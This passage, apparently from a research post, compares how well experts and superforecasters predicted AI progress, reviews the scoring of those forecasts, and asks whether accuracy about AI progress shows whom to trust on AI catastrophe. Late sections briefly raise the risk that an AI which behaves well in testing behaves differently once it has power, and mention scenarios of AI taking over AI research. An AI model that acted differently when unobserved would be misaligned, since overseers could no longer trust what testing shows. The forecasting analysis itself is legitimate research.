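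METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much faster AI itself improves more directly than success on tasks does. After examining internal data and interviewing employees for 11 weeks, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

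Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

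Even if the central figure is right, it supports both sides. It would mean that progress has accelerated, mostly because of AI. But by mid-August, agents at OpenAI were already working about three hours for every hour worked by research staff. If Anthropic uses agents as heavily, a great deal of extra labour has only doubled its pace of progress. In that case, either an hour of an agent's work is worth much less than an hour of a person's, or bottlenecks are already slowing progress.

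In the November debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Erdil's estimate was "10-20%", which Patel's summary gives as around 20%. Erdil thought there was too little evidence that the feedback loop would continue for long without more computing power. Even Erdil's estimate is close to what METR's pilot participants had given a year earlier for only a threefold acceleration.

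Erdil doubts the speed of change more than AI's eventual effects. In a 2024 paper with Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil gave roughly even odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. So someone can doubt that AI research will suddenly accelerate and still expect much more economic change than most economists do.

### Measurements that would decide between the views

The most useful test of the feedback loop would be to measure how fast AI improves when computing power stays the same. If METR repeated its assessment and found that the pace had risen from twice the old rate to four times, without a matching increase in chips, Kokotajlo's view would look much stronger. A pace that stayed at about twice the old rate while agents took on more of the work would be good evidence for the bottlenecks. Another test would be to give AI month-long research projects, especially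 ones where it had to choose the question and judge the results itself.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even inside access doesn't always give a clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it only "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

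Economic growth would be a slow and unreliable test of how much AI speeds up the economy. The median economist expects average growth of 3.3% in the five years to 2030 under rapid AI progress and 2.0% under slow progress, but also gives a 10% chance that growth will be below 1.2% even if progress is rapid. The share of work hours in which people use generative AI should be more informative. Economists expect it to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 24% by 2030 under rapid progress and 8% under slow progress. They expect output per hour to grow by 3.2% a year under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress. If people use AI in a quarter of work hours and output per hour still grows by only 2% a year, the economists who expect small effects will have a much stronger case.

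None of this would settle the dispute in METR's pilot about whether acceleration would lead to extreme events.

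## Who was more accurate about AI progress

Enough AI forecasts have come due since 2022 to compare the two groups' accuracy. Nearly everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters were further off than experts in the 2022 tournament, but both groups' later forecasts have mostly been wrong.

### The first 38 answers from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the results AI achieved on four tests.

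| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but these results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four because they reflect the same improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would do badly on all of them.

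The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In mid-2025, AI solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal (Fortune, 2026). The next table gives scores for the forecasts of that medal, and lower scores are better.

| | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 | −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835 | −ln(0.086) ≈ 2.45 |
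| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups were badly wrong, and the superforecasters were worse. The gap of 1.32 between their log scores means that the experts gave the gold medal about 3.7 times (e^1.32) the probability that the superforecasters did. That is some reason to prefer the experts on this subject, but not a strong one, because an event with a probability of 2.3%, the superforecasters' forecast, happens about once in 43 times. If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have had the better Brier score, though only by 0.007.

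Across all 38 questions, the institute found that experts forecasting in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but only tied with them overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Both groups overestimated how fast it would advance, the experts by more. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 600,000 tonnes among experts and 320,000 among superforecasters. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes.

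Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts could reflect real knowledge of the field, or a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own subject that happened to match what occurred in AI. Four related AI tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

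Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Forecasting skill still mattered, since an educated sample of the public scored only about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

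### Checking LEAP's forecasts

Todd's October 2026 review covers the newer forecasts from the LEAP panel. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, a few months after writing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding that AI moved quickly suits Todd's views. Most of the review's figures match the original surveys, but a few need qualifying.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
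|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
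| Share of work that people do with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasters were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030, and AI did so about four years early. The public was less accurate, with a median forecast of 50%.

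Sources disagree about AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd reports 53% for the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, that is the difference between solving five and eight. Even the lower score matches the median expert's forecast for 2030, though a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by then.

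Todd says that AI passed the typical forecast for time horizons, three hours, in April 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest horizon was still 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model that could handle tasks of three hours and six minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours and, with more than seven months left in the forecast period, nearly reached the experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5.

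The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early.

The forecast in the last row of the table may be too low only because panelists started from a figure that was too low. LEAP told them that people used generative AI in 2% of work hours in late 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of about 40%, so panelists may have overestimated growth.

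Scoring long-range forecasts early also biases the results toward underestimates. An expert who predicted 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was too low, because AI has already passed that score, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. Any review written in 2026 will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates among the long-range questions, even if the panel made both equally often. The forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test, and they were mostly too low as well.

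Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the groups that underestimated AI the most. LEAP's results support this for the public, but only weakly for superforecasters, who expected slightly less progress than experts in the first surveys but slightly longer time horizons for the end of 2026. The XPT is better evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI.

Todd attributes part of the shared error to mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. If a test score that rises from 2% to 4% is doubling, it will go on to 8%, 16% and 32%, but a forecaster who sees a two-point gain may expect only two more points next time. Todd made this mistake in early 2025, and also hedged between the slower progress seen before 2024 and the faster progress since. AI stayed on the faster trend. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore still has to choose which trend to extend, and whether to treat it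 as linear or exponential.

### People who already expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to make forecasts about AI for that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

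| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
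| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five technical tests, some of the forecasters' predictions were too high and others too low, and two were almost exact. They had some advantages over the XPT's participants, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and many knew that OpenAI's o3 model had just raised several of the scores. Still, expecting fast progress plainly helped people predict test results in 2025.

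It was a worse guide to what happened outside the tests. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Some of that error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the growth rates people mentioned were also too low. Tripling was at the high end, and would have brought revenue from $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion, whereas it grew nearly fivefold. The public also worried much less about technology than the forecasters had expected.

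Within this group, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 were very slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could be chance. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what they mean for the following decade, because people disagree about how much the tests reflect real work.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

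Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. He says they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026, it had settled five prominent public predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Company leaders made three of the four failed predictions. Amodei said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

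The ledger counts only whether a prediction came true on time, so one that comes true three months late scores the same as one that never does. It also consists of the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd's rule has the opposite weakness, because it measures delays and so leaves out predictions that never come true. Neither source can be used yet to judge the leaders' most important claim. According to Murphy and colleagues, the leaders predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come.

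The best-documented forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They calculated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario, with 50% meaning that a change took twice as long, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

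That average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, instead of June as predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by type, raises the pace to 75%. By July 2026, with more data, the two had raised their overall estimate to about 75% as well.

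By autumn 2026, parts of the *AI 2027* scenario looked too cautious. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

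If METR is right, some of the people most convinced that AI would accelerate its own development still underestimated how soon it would. But this result is much less certain than a test score, because METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the 80% is a guess. At the low end of that range, AI would contribute only about a 1.2-times speed-up. Lifland and colleagues are also grading their own scenario, though they were open about their model's failure. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, a forecast that will be easy to check.

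### The mathematics that almost nobody predicted

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous. The proof came 16 months after the Olympiad gold medal. Earlier in 2026, AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in July.

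Several groups had forecast when AI would do something like this.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group in the 2023 debate | 2023 | 10% by 2030 |
| Sceptics in the 2023 debate | 2023 | 20% by 2030 |
| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | From October 2024 | Median of December 2035 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's experts | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
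| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The questions differed. Metaculus (2024) required an AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof may not count there because Alpöge guided Claude's approach. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, since AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The researchers' figure comes from the 2024 survey by AI Impacts.

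Their median forecast was about 28 years too late, even though they had the closest professional connection to AI research of any group in the table. Publishing AI research therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. LEAP's panel, which included many economists and policy specialists, did better, but it answered later, after the Olympiad result, so the comparison doesn't prove that economists understand AI better than the people who build it.

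LEAP's three forecasts also show how much a score depends on the deadline in the question. The same event settled all three, but the 10% forecast for 2027 gets a log score of 2.30, the 20% forecast for 2030 gets 1.61, and the 60% forecast for 2040 gets only 0.51. The 2040 forecast looks respectable on its own, but the three together show that the median expert thought the event was much more likely to happen in the 2030s than in the 2020s, and it happened the year after the survey.

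Experts and superforecasters gave LEAP similar answers about mathematics, so the results in that field do little to show which group was more accurate. They are much more useful for comparing individuals, because a quarter of the experts gave the outcome LEAP asked about at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave it no more than 10%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

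Todd attributes being so far off to having expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a truly new idea. This expectation was reasonable, and many people who disagreed about almost everything else shared it. When forecasters rely on the same assumption, having more of them agree does not protect against error.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

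In a 2025 study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but when researchers gave the test to AI, they found that a model from early 2025 had already done so. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters also drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biology.

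The experts were wrong partly because, although they knew what virologists do, they didn't know that the newest models could already do what they were forecasting. Knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than a virologist's knowledge of laboratory work, which lasts for years, so an impression of AI formed a year earlier may be useless.

The AI Digest's forecasters knew AI better and still underestimated this risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. They did better on the ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting on its own, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened. Many had argued that AI was unlikely to invent a truly new threat. That seems to have been correct, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also included helping people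 with only basic training to create a known threat.

These results concern tests and a company's own ratings. Solving laboratory problems on paper is only part of making a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The forecasters were wrong about how soon AI would reach the threshold, but these results don't show whether they were also wrong about how dangerous crossing it would be.

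### Where lower expectations were right

Todd, like most forecasters, expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly, but it doesn't show they were more accurate than people like Todd, who made the same prediction about the economy while expecting rapid technical progress. We will be able to tell which view is more accurate only if AI keeps improving at its present speed and economic growth still doesn't increase.

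Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews forecasts for 32 milestones by the 352 researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. About six years later, those forecasts looked "just right" overall. The large errors came afterwards, so a forecaster who corrects for them by predicting faster progress on everything is assuming that the recent pattern will continue.

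Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. One LEAP question concerned ForecastBench, a running test of how well AI predicts future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat them on it by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI had matched superforecasters by July 2026. That doesn't settle the question, which was about when AI would beat them. The comparison also relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, a design they had warned would help AI win early. Even so, the superforecasters' date looks closer than the experts'.

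Both groups may also have underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so fewer than one and a half doublings would bring it to eight. If it doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, before either group's date, and this time the superforecasters would have the smaller error.

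## Does accuracy about AI progress show whom to trust on catastrophe?

In the XPT, AI experts underestimated AI progress by less than superforecasters did, and they also thought a catastrophe was more likely. An argument from track records connects the two facts:

1. AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did.
2. People who are good at predicting AI progress are also good at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
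3. Therefore the experts' higher estimates of the risk deserve more weight.

A defender of the superforecasters can use the same form of argument:

1. Superforecasters predicted world events better than nearly everyone else.
2. People who are good at predicting world events are also good at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on how governments, companies and rival countries behave.
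3. Therefore the superforecasters' lower estimates deserve more weight.

### How strong the records are

On the four AI tests in the XPT, the experts gave the actual results about 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did, on average. The four results are too closely related to treat as independent, so 2.5 to 1 is a better estimate of how strongly they favour the experts than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios. Someone who began with no preference between the groups would then be about 72% confident in the experts on AI progress.

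It is also only partly true that the people who predicted AI progress best are the ones who worry most, as the argument requires. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of an AI catastrophe, failed to predict the rise of large language models. And in the 2023 debate, the sceptics' probability that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by 2030 was twice the concerned group's.

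The superforecasters' record is much longer, but it consists mostly of questions that closed within months. Not all skilled forecasters share their low estimates of AI risk. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expects more transformative change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results, and noted that Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters might share a social circle. Still, the estimate can depend on which accurate forecasters people trust, so short-run accuracy alone doesn't justify a low one.

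### Whether the skill carries over

Forecasters who answer many short-run questions learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. Sempere warns that expecting slow change may mislead them about the long run, and that they may not notice because they can't always tell where their intuitions come from.

Scores can also reward the habit for a long time before it fails. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. The second gets a slightly better (lower) Brier score every year until a pandemic starts, which takes 50 years on average. If it starts in the 50th year, their total scores are about 0.98 and 1, so the first forecaster moves ahead only then, and anyone who compared their records a year earlier would have picked the wrong person. The log score would give the second forecaster an infinitely bad score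 once the pandemic started.

Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence anyone could predict world politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts approached five years ahead. His later work on 25-year forecasts was more encouraging, with a Brier score of 0.07 for experts, which Sempere calls not terrible. But a low score is easy to get when few of the events happen. If 7% of them do, someone who gives every event a 0% chance also scores 0.07.

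Some evidence supports listening to specialists, though not to every specialist with a dramatic theory. Dan Luu's review of long-range technology predictions, quoted by Sempere, found that the more accurate forecasters had deep knowledge of their field and had learned from their past errors. People who applied one big idea to everything did badly, whether the idea was environmental doom or near-infinite wealth.

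Doubt about the second step of the argument greatly reduces the value of a good record. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that skill at predicting AI progress carries over to judging catastrophe, and that otherwise the record is irrelevant. Their confidence in the experts on catastrophe is then

0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 50% ≈ 54%

which is barely more than if they had never seen the test results. Modest confidence in the superforecasters' understanding of governments could easily outweigh it.

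### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears in the XPT

The XPT offered a direct check because the same people answered short-run questions and estimated long-run risks. If the most accurate participants had given unusually high or low risk estimates, that would have been a reason to take those estimates more seriously. Using the first 38 questions to resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

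This counts against both arguments from track records, but 38 questions could not settle the matter, partly because luck affects scores and makes any real link look weaker. Suppose skill explains a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck explains the rest. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as only 0.1 (0.2 × √0.25). Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the organisers could easily have missed a link that weak, though they would have had a good chance of noticing a strong one.

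The questions were also poorly suited to settling the dispute. A participant could do well on many of them by assuming that little would change, and only some were about AI. Someone who thinks knowledge of AI matters most would want the correlation for the AI questions alone, but there were too few of those to estimate it reliably.

Another problem is that the people most and least worried about AI made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could hardly favour one side. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Karger and colleagues suspect that these people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and feel freer to do so when nobody can soon prove them wrong. A more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the years before that.

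By 2030, more of the XPT's 172 questions will have answers, and some will better show which group was more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (99% against 91%). The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-run risk. That would test the second step more closely than anything available now.

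### What ten safe years would show

It might seem that people could just wait and see whether a catastrophe happens. But safe years teach very little. At the end of the 2023 debate, the concerned group's median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If each side spreads its risk evenly over the 77 years from 2023, the concerned group expects a 2.6% chance of catastrophe in the first ten years and the sceptics expect 0.016%. The probabilities of ten safe years are therefore 97.4% and 99.984%, and their ratio is

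99.984 / 97.4 ≈ 1.03

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would move only from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the sceptics.

The result depends on when the concerned group expects a catastrophe. In the table, the group's total probability of catastrophe stays at 20%, while the share that falls in the first ten years varies.

| Share of the 20% in the first ten years | Factor by which ten safe years favour the sceptics | Confidence in the sceptics, starting from 50% | Concerned group's risk for the other 67 years |
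|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (13%) | 1.03 | 50.7% | 17.9% |
| Half | 1.11 | 52.6% | 11.1% |
| All | 1.25 | 55.6% | 0% |

If all the danger falls in the first decade, the concerned group would see no further risk once that decade had passed safely. But survival would be only weak evidence that the sceptics had been right all along, because the concerned group had expected an 80% chance of it. Even reaching 2100 safely would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to one.

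Survival counts against a forecast of doom by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of doom over the period. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would lose by a factor of a little over 1.1 to a forecast of almost no risk. Survival would clearly refute only a forecaster who was nearly certain of early doom. A catastrophe in the first ten years would favour the concerned group's evenly spread forecast by about 167 to one, but people might not survive to compare the forecasts.

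Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against high forecasts if people act on the warnings. Sempere notes that a high forecast may lead people to take precautions, which make the disaster less likely. A forecaster could estimate the risk without precautions, but nobody could score that estimate once people had taken them.

### Paying people to predict each other

One way to score forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcome is to compare them with other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong records, dividing them into independent groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

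People could also converge on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once all three say zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe it would lead all three of them to the same answer, they can only settle on 500 million.

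In an experiment with 1,284 people in June 2021, the method worked almost as well as ordinary scoring. Participants forecast end-of-month values such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that their bonus would depend on the real outcomes, on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, or on luck. The table shows median error relative to the luck group's average, so lower is better.

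| Basis of the bonus | Median error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| Real outcomes | −0.53 |

On a second measure, which also covered people's high and low estimates, those who predicted real outcomes did slightly better. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on real outcomes that would be known within weeks. No outcome will be known that soon for a question about 2100, so the experiment doesn't show that the panel's answers to such a question would be accurate.

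The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about matching others. With weights a and b on the two aims, the best answer is

(a × own estimate + b × expected answer of others) / (a + b)

If forecasters have no reason to expect others to disagree, their own estimate matches the one they expect from others, and their best answer is what they believe. But suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% and expects others to say 1%. If the truth and matching others count equally, the best answer is 10.5%. If the prize makes matching others four times as important as the truth, the best answer is 4.8%.

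The proposal addresses this problem by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster can safely use it. This works for facts that others can look up, but it doesn't help someone who draws a different conclusion from the same facts as everyone else, which is the usual situation in the dispute about AI.

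The XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that people with good judgement see less danger, but it could also arise without any difference in judgement, because many people assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

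Such a mistake could affect the ranking. Suppose the group median is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and everyone predicts that others share their view. Someone who believes 0.088% misses by 0.29 percentage points, while someone who believes 5% misses by 4.62. If the score uses squared distance, the second person's penalty is about 250 times as large. The people with the lowest estimates would therefore look like the best judges of opinion even if they knew no more about it than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute was still testing whether people who predict others' views well also make reliable long-range forecasts.

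### Technical forecasts and political ones

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even the people who predicted AI best have little advantage in predicting what matters next. ("Alpha" is a finance term for an edge over the market.) They did well by taking steady trends in AI seriously when the implications sounded like science fiction. But politics, the economy and relations between countries will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and none of these follows a steady trend.

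Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. It correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by AI agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political forecasts were much less accurate. It predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, and AI that changed people's political views. Similarly, *AI 2027* has been roughly right about technology, but it predicted that China would combine its AI companies' work by mid-2026, and those companies still compete.

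This is a small sample, mostly from one person, and Nardo chose which forecasts to discuss. But the AI Digest's forecasters were also much more accurate about the results of technical tests than about company revenue and public opinion. Kokotajlo's political errors were mostly in the same direction, because he expected AI to disrupt society more than it did. That is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of social collapse, even from someone with an excellent technical record.

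Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could still stop AI that had already done great damage. The answer depends partly on how governments would respond, so skill at predicting AI test results is poor evidence of whom to trust on this question. Superforecasters have a better claim to that trust, but a modest one, because they have predicted sanctions and elections a few months ahead, but not how states would react to something that has never happened. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict unprecedented events.

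Other parts of the risk are technical, such as whether an AI that behaves well in testing would still behave well once it had power. A record of forecasting geopolitics doesn't help much with those. Nardo also credits the successful AI forecasters with predicting misalignment, but none of the successes listed from Kokotajlo's essay is a clear example of that.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI might now be able to help judge between the experts and the superforecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

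The best human forecasters and the best AI systems now perform very similarly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining lead could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms, though the difference was too small to establish which was better.

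In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) considers AI close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he thought it couldn't compete with them. He changed his mind mainly because AI can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer a single question. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also warns that the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

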